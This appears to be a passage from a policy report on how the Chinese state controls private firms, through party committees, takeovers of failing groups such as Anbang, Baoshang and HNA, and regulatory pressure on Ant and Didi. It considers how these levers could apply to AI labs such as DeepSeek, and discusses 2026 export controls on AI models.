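| The chairman is also party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

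Lin and Milhaupt conclude that private firms were mainly signalling loyalty without letting the party into their governance. The percentages in the table cover only firms that amended their charters, so the 36.6% that promised to consult the committee is about 53 companies, or roughly 2% of all private firms in the sample. The change could be serious for those 53, since a board that must consult the committee first may find it awkward to ignore its advice.

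Shareholders can also reject charter amendments. In January 2017 Tianjin Real Estate Development, a state-controlled company, failed to get the two-thirds vote it needed to amend its charter. The state's asset managers then paused amendments at firms where the state held less than two thirds of the shares. The company's amendment passed almost unanimously in May.

By 2022 almost half of listed private firms had a party clause in their charters. The most likely cause of this seemingly dramatic change is that the securities regulator, the CSRC, added a party clause to its model charter for listed companies in January 2022. CVTE adopted the standard wording that April, and the wording only repeats the Company Law's duty to provide for a party organisation. As the shareholder adviser Glass Lewis noted, the CSRC had already told listed companies to establish party organisations in its 2018 governance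 code. In that code, the CSRC asked only state-controlled companies to put party work in their charters.

None of this research covers the leading AI labs, which are unlisted, listed in Hong Kong or part of groups with offshore parents. NetEase, which is listed in New York and Hong Kong, told American investors in its 2022 annual report that neither its own articles of association nor those of its operating companies contained any Communist Party charter. DeepSeek plans to list in Shanghai, and would probably have to adopt the standard clause if it did. Officials who wanted more than the standard clause could ask for a consultation clause at the same time.

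### Command channel or show of loyalty

Johnson's *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* presents the committees as part of a campaign to restore the party's authority over business after the regulatory crackdowns of 2020 and 2021. Von Carnap's *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (2025) argues that party cells, golden shares and pressure tactics make it doubtful that Chinese technology firms are autonomous. The best argument for doubting their autonomy is party discipline. Under Article 16 of the party's constitution, a lower organisation may ask a higher one to reconsider a decision, but if the higher one refuses, the lower one must carry out the decision and keep its disagreement private. An executive who is also party secretary must therefore obey higher party organisations outside the company.

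Managers tend to describe the committees as much less powerful. NetEase's public affairs director told the researchers in Guangdong that the committee had no influence on commercial decisions. The chief executive of Lion TCR, a small biotechnology firm, had set up a committee at officials' request and described its function as symbolic. Both have an interest in saying so, though. NetEase has foreign shareholders to reassure, and few managers would tell visiting foreign academics that the party overrules them.

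Statistical studies provide a partial check on such accounts. They have linked party organisations in private firms to more charitable giving, better social insurance for employees, more green innovation and higher-quality audits. The party branch may not be the cause, because firms with good political connections may be more likely both to welcome a branch and to give to charity. Owners also would not normally fight decisions like these, so the links are much weaker evidence of command than a finding that committees had made companies abandon profitable products or share technology with a competitor.

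Aifang Ma's account fits the evidence best. Companies cooperate with party-building when it eases their dealings with regulators and lose interest when it becomes a nuisance, but the party has the stronger position because it starts, changes and ends the process. On this reading, a committee can transmit an order, and management obeys because of what regulators could do next. *From “China Inc.” to “CCP Inc.”* (Blanchette, 2020) likewise treats party organisations in firms as one part of a larger system that includes state investment funds. Committees most clearly affect how companies handle content. There is little evidence that they decide research budgets or partnerships at private firms.

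### What a committee could do at an AI lab

A party committee at a private lab cannot dismiss the founder, because shareholders elect the directors and the board appoints the managers. Zeng points out in *Corporate Governance in China* that Chinese law gives shareholders strong rights and that most companies have a few large shareholders who can dominate the board. At DeepSeek, Liang is the shareholder in that position.

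The party can discipline founders who are members, such as Jack Ma, but not those who have never joined. The five penalties are a warning, a severe warning, removal from party posts, probation and expulsion. None of them affects a founder's shares or job, but they could still frighten a founder who took them as a sign that regulators or prosecutors would act next.

The committee has no power to transfer staff. It could urge party members to volunteer for a posting to a joint project, and some might feel unable to refuse, but only the employer can reassign them under their contracts. Members can also leave the party. An engineer with offers from several labs might accept expulsion to stay in their current job, though expulsion would matter far more to someone hoping for a career in a state institute.

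Model weights and code belong to the company. A party secretary who is also head of research might be able to order their release, but only under the authority of the research position. An engineer who copied them at the party committee's request, without management's consent, could be prosecuted for stealing trade secrets.

The committee would be most useful for carrying out a decision that the founder had already accepted. It could explain the joint project to staff, find volunteers, and warn the district party if important researchers were thinking of resigning. These abilities would also worry foreign partners, because party members seconded to the project would still have to obey the party. If the project had a laboratory in China, the laboratory would need a party organisation once three party members worked there, so the other governments would have to decide in advance whether they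 could accept one.

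## State takeovers of failing groups: Anbang, Baoshang and HNA

When a company is failing, Chinese regulators and courts can dismiss its founder and cancel shares, which a party committee cannot do. Between 2018 and 2022 they did both at the insurer Anbang, the regional lender Baoshang Bank and HNA, a conglomerate built around an airline. Officials spent about two years on each group, settling with creditors and moving the sound parts to new owners. The controlling shareholders lost their entire stakes, and the men who had led the groups ended up in custody.

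### Administrative takeover and court reorganisation

In an administrative takeover, a financial regulator replaces a firm's management for a limited time. Article 64 of the Commercial Bank Law allows this when a bank has, or is likely to have, a credit crisis that seriously threatens its depositors. The 1995 English text in CECC's *Commercial Bank Law (Chinese and English Text)* gives this power to the central bank, but the banking regulator now holds it, as China Justice Observer notes.

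To take over a bank, the regulator must publish a decision that names the bank and the body that will run it, and gives the reasons and the time limit. That body exercises the management's powers from the day the decision takes effect. The bank still owes its existing debts, and the takeover may not last longer than two years, even with an extension.

The Insurance Law has similar rules but a lower threshold for takeovers. Regulators may take over an insurer that is insolvent, or one whose illegal activities harm the public interest and threaten its solvency, according to City News Service. The second ground allows them to act while the insurer is still paying its bills. During a takeover, they can also ask border officers to stop the insurer's managers from leaving China and ask the judicial authorities to prevent the managers from disposing of their property.

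A takeover does not by itself transfer shares. Under separate rules in the Insurance Law, if a shareholder seriously damages an insurer through deals with related companies and so endangers its solvency, the regulator can order the shareholder to correct the problem, restrict the shareholder's rights in the meantime, and finally order a sale of the shares.

Reorganisation is a court procedure open to companies in any industry. Under the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law, in force since 2007, a company or one of its creditors can apply if the company cannot pay its debts as they fall due and either its assets do not cover its liabilities or it clearly lacks the means to pay. A company can also enter reorganisation when it is clearly likely to reach that point. The court appoints an administrator, and creditors must stop seizing assets.

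The state can lead this process because the law lets the court appoint a "liquidation group" as administrator, and government officials may belong to it. A reorganisation plan is due within six months, or nine with an extension. Creditors vote in classes, and a class approves the plan if a majority of the creditors present agree and hold at least two thirds of the debt in that class. Shareholders also vote if the plan affects their rights. But the court can impose the plan on a class that refuses it, if the plan meets certain fairness tests. Shareholders of an insolvent company can therefore lose their shares without consent or compensation, on the reasoning that the shares were already worthless.

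### Anbang: a 60.8 billion yuan rescue and an 18-year sentence

Wu Xiaohui founded Anbang in 2004 as a small car insurer. It grew by selling short-term policies that worked like high-interest deposits, and spent the money on companies and property, including about $2 billion on New York's Waldorf Astoria hotel. By the time of the takeover, it had assets of $310 billion and was China's third-largest insurer, according to *China's financial regulator takes over the country's third largest insurance company* (2018), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT.

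The insurance regulator sent work teams into Anbang in mid-2017, China Banking News reported, and the police detained Wu that June. On 23 February 2018 the regulator formally took over the company for a year, on the ground that illegal business practices might seriously threaten its solvency. It also announced that prosecutors had charged Wu with fundraising fraud and embezzlement. The regulator described Anbang's operations as stable, so it was evidently relying on the looser of the two grounds for takeover in the Insurance Law.

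A working group led by He Xiaofeng, an official of the insurance regulator, took over the powers of Anbang's shareholders' meeting and board. Its other members came from the central bank, the banking and securities regulators and the foreign-exchange agency. Caixin Global's *Anbang Taken Over by Insurance Regulator* (2018) reported that Anbang's debts would not change, so policyholders could expect payment in full.

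In April 2018 the Insurance Security Fund, which insurers finance through a levy, put 60.804 billion yuan into Anbang. The company's registered capital was 61.9 billion yuan both before and after. If the old capital had been genuine, the new money would have bought about half the company:

60.804 ÷ (61.9 + 60.804) = 0.496, or 49.6%

Instead, the fund received almost all of it:

60.804 ÷ 61.9 = 0.982, or 98.2%

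Regulators cancelled the old private shareholders' capital, which accounts for the difference. They had found that much of this capital was Anbang's own insurance money, which companies linked to Wu had put back into Anbang as if it were new investment. Only two state-owned companies, the carmaker SAIC and the oil company Sinopec, kept their small stakes.

A Shanghai court convicted Wu on 10 May, five weeks after the fund's investment, and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. DW's *Chinese court jails ex-Anbang boss for fraud* (2018) put the fraud at 62.25 billion yuan, though prosecutors had alleged about 65.2 billion. The court also ordered 10.5 billion yuan of his property confiscated. He appealed and lost in August.

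In February 2019 the regulator extended the takeover for a second year. In June the fund and the two remaining shareholders set up Dajia Insurance Group, with capital of 20.36 billion yuan. Dajia took over Anbang's life insurance, pensions and asset management businesses, and a new subsidiary later took on its property insurance. Anbang kept the legal disputes and the remaining debts.

The takeover ended on 22 February 2020, when it reached the two-year limit. The regulator said that Anbang had by then paid out all 1.5 trillion yuan of the short-term policies it had sold before the takeover. Anbang announced in September 2020 that it would dissolve.

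In 2018 the regulator promised that Anbang would stay private and find new private investors. In 2021 the security fund tried to sell its stake in Dajia, together with Sinopec's, for at least 33.57 billion yuan, but it seems not to have found a buyer. The state therefore remained in control of a large insurer for years after what was meant to be a temporary rescue.

The working group could control Anbang's foreign assets because Anbang owned them through subsidiaries. Whoever ran the parent could replace the subsidiaries' directors and sell the subsidiaries' assets, without first needing a foreign court to recognise the takeover. The group sold the Dutch insurer Vivat with the approval of the Dutch authorities. Its largest sale, of 15 American hotels to the South Korean firm Mirae for $5.8 billion, failed. Mirae agreed to the purchase in September 2019 but withdrew the following spring. The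 seller sued in Delaware, and the court ruled for Mirae in November 2020, partly because the hotels had changed how they operated during the pandemic without Mirae's consent.

### Baoshang Bank: losses for large creditors

Baoshang Bank, based in Baotou in Inner Mongolia, belonged to the financier Xiao Jianhua, whose Tomorrow group held 89% of its shares. Xiao disappeared from a Hong Kong hotel in January 2017 and was then held in custody on the mainland. Zhou Xuedong, the central bank official who led the takeover, later wrote that Tomorrow had used 209 shell companies to take out 156 billion yuan in loans from the bank between 2005 and 2019, all of which went bad.

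The central bank and the banking regulator announced on 24 May 2019 that they were taking over Baoshang Bank, initially for a year. They made China Construction Bank, one of the big state-owned banks, the custodian, and its staff ran Baoshang's daily business under the takeover group. Branches stayed open. This arrangement solved a staffing problem, since a regulator has few people who know how to run a bank.

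The authorities guaranteed all personal deposits at Baoshang in full, along with claims by companies and other banks of up to 50 million yuan. Creditors with larger claims had to negotiate and recovered about 90% on average. Lenders had long assumed that Beijing would not let any bank default, so even this modest loss frightened them. Small banks across China found it harder to borrow, and the central bank had to supply extra cash to the market.

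The deposit insurance fund financed much of the settlement by buying creditors' claims, with liquidity support from the central bank. On 30 April 2020 the fund, regional government bodies and other investors set up Mengshang Bank with 20 billion yuan of capital. The new bank took over Baoshang's business in Inner Mongolia, while Huishang Bank, from Anhui province, took the branches in Beijing, Shenzhen, Chengdu and Ningbo. The takeover then ran for another six months, until November, to complete the transfers.

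On 13 November 2020 Baoshang wrote off all 6.5 billion yuan of its capital bonds, plus unpaid interest, and the holders lost their entire investment. No Chinese bank had written off such bonds before. They pay more interest than ordinary bonds because their terms let the bank cancel them if regulators find that it cannot survive.

At the end of October 2020, Baoshang had assets of about 450 million yuan and liabilities of about 206 billion. A Beijing court accepted the bankruptcy case on 23 November and declared the bank bankrupt on 7 February 2021. Officials did not need Xiao's signature or a conviction to dispose of the bank. He was not sentenced until August 2022, when a Shanghai court gave him 13 years for crimes that included bribery and illegally taking deposits, and fined Tomorrow 55 billion yuan.

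### HNA: a working group, then 321 companies in one case

HNA was not a bank or an insurer, so no regulator could take over the whole group. Chen Feng and Wang Jian had built it from Hainan Airlines, which began flying in 1993. The group borrowed heavily to buy assets abroad, including a quarter of the hotel company Hilton, part of Deutsche Bank and the American electronics distributor Ingram Micro. Wang died in an accident in France in 2018. By mid-2019 HNA owed more than 700 billion yuan, and then the pandemic grounded its aircraft.

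On 29 February 2020 HNA announced that the Hainan provincial government had, at HNA's request, formed a working group to deal with the company's debts. The group's leader, Gu Gang, came from a province-owned company and became HNA's executive chairman. Chen remained chairman in name. No statute on takeovers applied, and none was necessary, because HNA's own board appointed the officials. Without the intervention, HNA would probably have faced a disorderly collapse.

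The working group spent most of the next year establishing what HNA owned, which meant tracing the shareholdings and debts of more than 2,000 companies, many of which had lent to one another or guaranteed one another's debts. On 29 January 2021 HNA disclosed that creditors had asked the Hainan High People's Court to reorganise it. The court accepted the case in February and appointed a liquidation group as administrator, which put the officials' work under the court's authority.

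In March the court merged the cases of 321 HNA companies. A merged reorganisation pools the companies' assets and cancels the debts between them, and outside creditors claim against the pool. A lender to a healthy subsidiary may therefore get less than if that subsidiary had been reorganised separately. The 2007 law has no rule on merging cases, so judges relied on guidance from the Supreme People's Court, which reserves the practice for companies whose affairs are too entangled to separate. The bankruptcy bill now before the legislature would write the practice into law, according to Global Neighbours' *China Rewrites the Rules of Financial Failure*.

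In September 2021 the administrator chose Liaoning Fangda, a private steel and coal group, to buy the airlines, and a company owned by Hainan province to buy the airports. Fangda committed about 41 billion yuan. Later that month the police detained Chen and HNA's chief executive, Tan Xiangdong, on suspicion of crimes. The court approved the plans on 31 October, and Fangda took control of the airlines on 8 December. HNA declared the reorganisation complete in April 2022.

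HNA's creditors bore most of the cost. Ordinary creditors of Hainan Airlines received cash for the first 100,000 yuan they were owed. About 36% of the rest became shares in the airline, valued at 3.18 yuan each, well above the market price, and other HNA companies took over the remaining 64%. Many creditors of the wider group received units in a trust that holds the leftover businesses, and their return depends on what those businesses earn or sell for.

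The founders and a charity they had set up, which was the largest shareholder on paper, lost their entire interest in HNA. Small investors in the listed airline kept their shares, but the airline doubled the total number and gave the new ones to creditors and Fangda.

HNA sold Ingram Micro to an American investment firm for $7.2 billion in 2021. The HNA subsidiary that owned a Manhattan office tower, 245 Park Avenue, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, and a New York property company later took over the building. Under China's bankruptcy law, proceedings cover a debtor's property abroad, but foreign judges decide whether to give them any effect there. The second draft of the new bankruptcy law is meant to clarify this and provides for judicial assistance between countries, according to Xinhua's *China mulls 2nd draft revision on enterprise bankruptcy law* (2026).

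### How the cases compare

| | Anbang | Baoshang Bank | HNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal route | Administrative takeover | Administrative takeover, then bankruptcy | Working group by consent, then court reorganisation |
| Time taken | 24 months | About 21 months | About 26 months |
| Who paid | Insurance Security Fund | Deposit insurance fund, central bank, large creditors and bondholders | Creditors and Fangda |
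| What old shareholders kept | Private owners nothing; two state companies under 2% | Nothing | Founders nothing; small investors in the airline a diluted stake |
| Foreign assets | Reached through subsidiaries; one big sale failed in court | None of importance | Some sold; others lost to foreign creditors or partners |
| Main owner afterwards | State-run fund | State bodies | A private group for the airlines, the province for the airports |

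The money in the table went to policyholders, depositors and lenders, or into the business, and none went to the old controlling owners. This is why the state could acquire 98% of a huge insurer for 60.8 billion yuan, about a tenth of what investors thought DeepSeek was worth in October 2026. The shareholders of a solvent lab would be entitled to compensation, and the state would have no fraudulent capital to cancel.

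Officials controlled each group within days but, despite their power, needed about two years to find out what it owned, value it and transfer it. At HNA they first had to work out which company owed money to which. An AI lab has far fewer subsidiaries and creditors, so the accounting would be quicker.

### Whether the same methods would work on an AI lab

Pending legislation would strengthen the takeover powers without extending them to technology companies. Caixin Global (2025) reported that a draft revision of the banking supervision law would widen oversight to banks' major shareholders and controllers and let regulators force transfers of assets. The law firm Han Kun (2026) lists the firms that the draft adds, and all are financial, such as consumer finance companies and financial holding companies. The revision might affect Tencent as the largest shareholder of WeBank, an online bank,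 but using the law against Tencent's AI lab would be a great stretch.

The second draft, from August 2026, has a separate chapter on handling failing institutions, according to Xinhua. Yicai's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议于11月2日至6日在北京举行* (2026) reported that a broader Finance Law was on the legislature's agenda for 2 to 6 November. The legislature did not pass it in that session.

Bankruptcy law applies to AI labs, and some of them may well fail, since training costs a lot and competitors give their models away. If a lab could not pay for computing power rented from a state-owned telephone company, the telephone company could ask a court to reorganise the lab. The court could appoint city officials to the liquidation group. The reorganisation plan could then cancel the existing shares and give the lab to a state investor in return for new money. The state investor would gain control of the company,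 including its model weights and code, under existing law.

Getting from there to a joint project would be harder. The administrator has to recover money for creditors, and the lab's unpublished models might be its most valuable asset. Sharing them abroad for free would leave creditors with less money, so creditors would probably vote against it unless someone paid. Officials also might not be free to choose the buyer. Huang Haihua, a spokesman for the legislature's legal commission, said the second draft of the bankruptcy law requires open recruitment of investors unless the creditors' meeting decides otherwise.

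China's strongest AI labs are far from bankruptcy. DeepSeek, for example, raised more than 150 billion yuan in 2026. Officials could push a lab towards insolvency by blocking its listing or its access to chips, but the lab would be worth much less by the time they acquired it.

The biggest difference between a lab and the three groups is staff. Insurance policies and aircraft stay with a company when its managers change, and policyholders and passengers barely noticed the new management. Researchers, however, can resign on 30 days' notice under Chinese labour law. Reorganisation would remove one of their main reasons to stay, because share options become worthless when the court cancels the shares. A new owner could issue new options, but would be competing for researchers with laboratories that had no officials on site.

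Two years is also far too long for a takeover in AI, where Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 within months. If a takeover delayed a lab's training by even six months, a joint project might receive models that other labs had already surpassed.

Some of these techniques would also work at an AI lab. The most useful is probably a working group like HNA's, because it needs no takeover statute. If the founder agreed, the lab's board could appoint officials as directors or executives, and they could list its models, chips and key staff before anyone decided what to contribute. But a founder with plenty of money has much less reason to request such help than HNA's Chen Feng had. Officials could also bring in engineers from a rival lab to run the systems, as they brought in China Construction Bank to help run Baoshang, but those engineers would then see the lab's secrets.

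The state can also move a business to a new company and leave unwanted owners with their shares in the old one, as it did with Anbang and Baoshang. The lab's servers, weights and customer contracts could be moved the same way if its management or a bankruptcy administrator agreed to sell them. Researchers would have to sign new employment contracts, and could refuse.

A criminal case against the founder would be the fastest way to change who runs a lab. It would be especially disruptive at DeepSeek because of Liang Wenfeng's control of the company. Detention would immediately remove him from daily management, but he would keep his votes and could still try to exercise them through a representative. The state could not take his shares as punishment without convicting him of an offence that allows confiscation.

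Prosecutors would also need a crime to charge. Wu and Xiao had raised enormous sums from the public, which gave prosecutors plenty of evidence of financial offences. DeepSeek's outside money comes from a few dozen professional investors who accepted its terms, so similar charges would be hard to support. Prosecutors could conceivably bring a tax, bribery or secrets case against almost any large company, but one against DeepSeek would frighten founders at other labs whose cooperation Beijing would also want.

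The threat of a takeover might be more effective than prosecution. After Anbang, founders know that the state can cancel a company's shares before a trial has finished, and they might sell or cooperate early to avoid that risk. There is no good way to measure how often this happens, because a founder who gave in would have strong reasons to call the decision voluntary.

Foreign shareholders would complicate a takeover at labs that still have a Cayman parent. Anbang and HNA had parent companies in China that held their foreign assets, so officials who controlled the parent could also direct the foreign holdings. MiniMax has an offshore parent above its Chinese business. Officials who took over that business would control the people and computers in China, but would have no authority over the parent, which is the company foreign investors own.

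## Orders from regulators: Ant Group, Didi and the AI labs

Regulators have no power to take over a solvent technology company, but they can block things it needs to do, such as selling shares or signing up customers. Between 2020 and 2023 they used this leverage to remake the payments company Ant Group and to push the ride-hailing company Didi off the New York Stock Exchange. The state did not take a controlling stake in either company. Officials now use similar methods on AI labs, telling them which chips to buy, whose money to accept and what to register before they release a model abroad.

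### From a summons to a fine

A regulator unhappy with a company often starts by summoning its managers to a meeting, known as a *yuetan*. The Banking Supervision Law and the Cybersecurity Law provide for such meetings. A summons imposes no penalty, so the company usually has nothing to challenge in court. Officials may publish a one-line notice or keep the meeting quiet. They can also use the meeting to give informal guidance.

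A formal investigation lets officials enter a company's offices and copy its records. At the same time, a stock exchange may postpone the company's listing, or the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) may order app stores to remove its app. These measures cost the company money every day, and the investigation may have no firm end date. The company therefore has a strong reason to offer concessions before anyone has found that it broke the law.

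Regulators usually direct a company through a rectification plan, a list of changes that the company drafts and the regulator accepts. Because the company nominally proposes the changes, the plan can include promises that no law requires.

Regulators tend to impose the fine last. Under the Administrative Penalties Law, they must first tell the company the facts and reasons. The company may ask for a hearing if the fine is large, and can sue afterwards. Ant and Didi both publicly accepted their fines instead of contesting them. By then a fine was good news for the companies because it meant the case was nearly over.

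### Ant Group: a stopped listing and a founder's votes

Ant, Alibaba's payments and lending affiliate, planned to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It was raising at least $34 billion, more than any company before it, at a valuation of about $315 billion. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech.

On 2 November the central bank and three other regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives. Their one-sentence notice made no accusation against Ant. The next day the Shanghai exchange postponed Ant's listing there, saying the summons and changes in financial regulation might mean Ant no longer met the conditions. Ant itself suspended its Hong Kong listing.

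The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the sale. But regulators also had a serious concern, because Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans and kept only about 2% of them on its own books, leaving banks and other investors with nearly all the risk. A draft rule published on the day of the summons would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of the loans they issued jointly with banks.

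Regulators summoned Ant again in December 2020 and April 2021. They published their demands but not the rectification plan that Ant wrote in response. Their main demand was that Ant become a financial holding company, which would put it under the central bank's supervision and make it hold more capital. New rules already required a licence for many groups that controlled several kinds of financial firm. Ant had offered in its prospectus to put a subsidiary under those rules, but in April 2021 it agreed to apply as a whole group. It also moved its consumer lending into a newly licensed company. More than two years after agreeing to apply, it was still waiting for the holding company licence.

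No published act required Ma to give up control. Reuters reported in April 2021 that meetings with regulators had led Ant to explore ways for him to leave, which Ant denied. In January 2023 Ant announced that his share of the votes would fall from 53.46% to 6.2%. Most of his votes had come from two partnerships that held shares for founders and staff, and the new arrangement gave other people control of them without the state buying any shares.

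Liang Wenfeng's control of DeepSeek depends on the same arrangement. If he gave up the three partnerships through which he appears to vote, he would keep only the 25.6% he holds directly.

In July 2023, 32 months after the process began, regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.12 billion yuan (about $1 billion) for breaking rules on consumer protection, payments, money laundering and other matters. They said Ant had corrected most of its problems. A day later Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, three quarters less than in 2020.

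### Didi: a review that lasted a year

Didi sold shares in New York on 30 June 2021, raising $4.4 billion at a valuation of about $68 billion. According to the Wall Street Journal, the CAC had suggested weeks earlier that Didi delay the sale and check its network security. The company seems to have treated this as advice. No published rule clearly required its Cayman parent to get the CAC's approval for an overseas listing.

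Two days after the sale, the CAC announced a cybersecurity review and told Didi to stop registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app, saying that Didi had collected personal data illegally. It soon extended the order to 25 related apps. Existing users could still book rides, but only Didi's competitors could sign up new ones. Officials from seven agencies, including the police and the Ministry of State Security, then began an inspection at Didi's offices.

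The legal basis for the review of Didi was thin. The rules in force dealt with purchases of network products and services by operators of critical infrastructure, and the CAC did not say publicly which purchase it was examining. New rules expressly required a review of platforms that hold data on more than a million users and want to list abroad only from February 2022. The old rules also provided for a review lasting a few months, with extensions for complicated cases, but Didi's lasted more than a year.

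Didi's delisting from the New York Stock Exchange was the most expensive concession, and no published decision required it. Bloomberg reported in November 2021 that regulators had asked Didi's executives for a plan to delist. Didi announced the move in December and later warned shareholders that it could not finish the review and return to normal business unless it delisted. Shareholders approved the plan in May 2022. The shares left the exchange in June at about $2.30, compared with $14 in the initial public offering.

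In July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about 4.6% of its 2021 revenue and close to the 5% maximum under the personal information law. It also fined the chairman and the president 1 million yuan each. The CAC described 16 breaches, such as collecting passengers' facial data and screenshots from users' phones. It also said Didi had endangered national security, but would not publish the details for security reasons. The main app returned to app stores only in January 2023.

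### What the campaign cost, and why it changed direction

The fines were small compared with the companies' losses in value. Ant's fine was about $1 billion, while its valuation fell by around $236 billion. Alibaba, which owned a third of Ant, paid an antitrust fine of 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021 and lost more than two thirds of its market value between October 2020 and October 2022. Venture investment in China also fell steeply after 2021. Regulators were not solely to blame, since interest rates rose in the United States, pandemic lockdowns hurt Chinese consumers, and tighter capital rules would have made Ant less profitable in any case.

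Angela Zhang's *High Wire* (2024) explains why regulation swings sharply from lax to harsh. In Zhang's account, China's top leaders know little about what happens inside companies and depend on agencies to tell them. While the leaders favour growth, an agency has little to gain from confronting a successful industry, and the companies lobby hard. Problems accumulate until something alarms the leaders. Agencies then compete to show loyalty and enlarge their own powers, and no official wants to look soft. Because the agencies all act at once, the result is harsher than anyone planned. Eventually the economic damage alarms the leaders too, and they signal that agencies should ease off.

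Zhang's model fits these events well. In December 2020 the Politburo called for an end to the "disorderly expansion of capital", and within months separate agencies had moved against Alibaba, Didi and the private tutoring industry. In March 2022 Vice-Premier Liu He promised policies to support the market, and Hong Kong's index of technology shares rose 22% that day. The model explains less well why officials chose particular targets. Ma's speech and Didi's decision to ignore the CAC probably mattered a great deal, and a theory about agencies' incentives does not predict either.

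The swings in policy would be a problem for a joint project even if Beijing sincerely wanted to take part. Officials who had encouraged a lab to share its research abroad could withdraw their encouragement without any change in the law.

### Instructions on chips, chatbots and American money

Officials' informal guidance to AI labs has mainly concerned which chips the labs buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed to sell in China under American export limits. Some companies that had planned to buy tens of thousands told their suppliers to stop work.

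Instructions to use Chinese chips have been less effective. The Financial Times had reported a month earlier that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and tried to use Huawei's to run the finished model. Alibaba and ByteDance also trained models in data centres in South-East Asia, where they could rent Nvidia chips that were hard to get in China.

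Under published rules in force since August 2023, a company must register a chatbot or other generative AI service with the CAC before opening it to the public in mainland China, if the service could influence public opinion. The company must submit a security assessment, which includes tests of how the model answers politically sensitive questions. The CAC can delay a launch by delaying registration. The rules do not apply to models that a lab uses only internally, so officials cannot rely on registration to learn everything a lab is developing.

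The first draft of these rules required all sources of training data to comply with China's information controls, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. This could have delayed new models by months, because the labs needed text from the wider internet. The final version focused more on what the models produce. Regulators had evidently accepted that the stricter rule would hold back an industry they wanted to grow.

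Guidance on investors is newer. In April 2026 the NDRC and other agencies told several private technology firms to reject American capital in funding rounds without explicit government approval, as Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reported. The "Meta deal" was Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Moonshot received this guidance. So did StepFun, according to Reuters' *China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports*, and officials told ByteDance that its existing shareholders should not sell shares to Americans without clearance.

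Nobody outside the government can say exactly what the guidance covers. For example, "American capital" may or may not include a Singaporean fund with some American investors, so a cautious lab might turn such a fund away.

### The July 2026 talks and what came of them

In July 2026 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that MOFCOM had been leading meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced AI models, including unreleased ones (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). NDRC officials also attended. Two of the sources said the limits might cover both open and closed models, but perhaps only future ones. One source said officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law, and restricting who may fund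 AI start-ups.

American policy had influenced the timing. In June Washington had ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its most advanced models, and two sources told Reuters that Chinese officials feared the United States would use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese software. *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), from the consultancy Trivium China, concludes that Beijing wanted the same kind of control over releases that Washington had. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the think tank FDD, points to a difficulty for Beijing, whose strategy of spreading Chinese models around the world by making them open becomes more dangerous as the models become more capable.

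Two weeks after the Reuters story, the Financial Times reported that MOFCOM's consultations also covered chip companies. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) says one aim was to stop important technology from passing into Western ownership.

The talks led to a draft, published on 16 October, in which MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. They invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026) and do not appear to have issued a final version by early December. *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the ministry called the revision routine, but the AI entries do not look routine after the July talks.

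The draft is much milder than the July reports suggested. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreigners could still use even a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (a connection through which one program uses another). Controls would apply if a lab installed such a model on computers abroad. MOFCOM's spokesperson said that labs publishing their technology as open source would get licences almost automatically, and that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain.

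Some exports would be banned outright, including AI that writes and varies malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work. A lab that did much work of this kind might have less to offer a joint project.

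| What officials discussed in July | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limiting overseas access to advanced models | Draft controls on transferring some technologies; use through websites, apps and APIs stays free |
| Including open and unreleased models | Near-automatic licences proposed for open-source releases; advance registration already in force |
| Making leaks or theft of AI technology a national security offence | Apparently no published rule |
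| Restricting who may fund AI start-ups | Apparently still informal guidance, as in April |

One requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the listed technologies, including by licensing them for use abroad, and must name the recipient, the country and the purpose. They must decide for themselves whether their technology is listed. The registration requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect.

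The announcement is a request for information and includes no requirement that the ministry agree to the export. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) quotes an account run by the state broadcaster as saying that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then released models openly and licensed them abroad. Other outlets treated this as permission. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reported that the two companies had "won state approval". The companies may well see it the same way, since they could hardly ignore a phone call from the ministry after registering.

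Chinese labs have continued to publish their best work. Z.ai, which took part in the July talks, had released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks later.

### How readily companies comply

Didi's New York listing is the best-known case of a company acting against a regulator's advice, and regulators punished Didi so severely that few large companies are likely to do the same. Most companies that resist do so more quietly. ByteDance and Alibaba stopped ordering a particular Nvidia chip when the CAC told them to, but rented other Nvidia chips abroad. DeepSeek tried Huawei's chips before going back to Nvidia's. Officials seem to have tolerated this, presumably because they wanted good models more than strict obedience.

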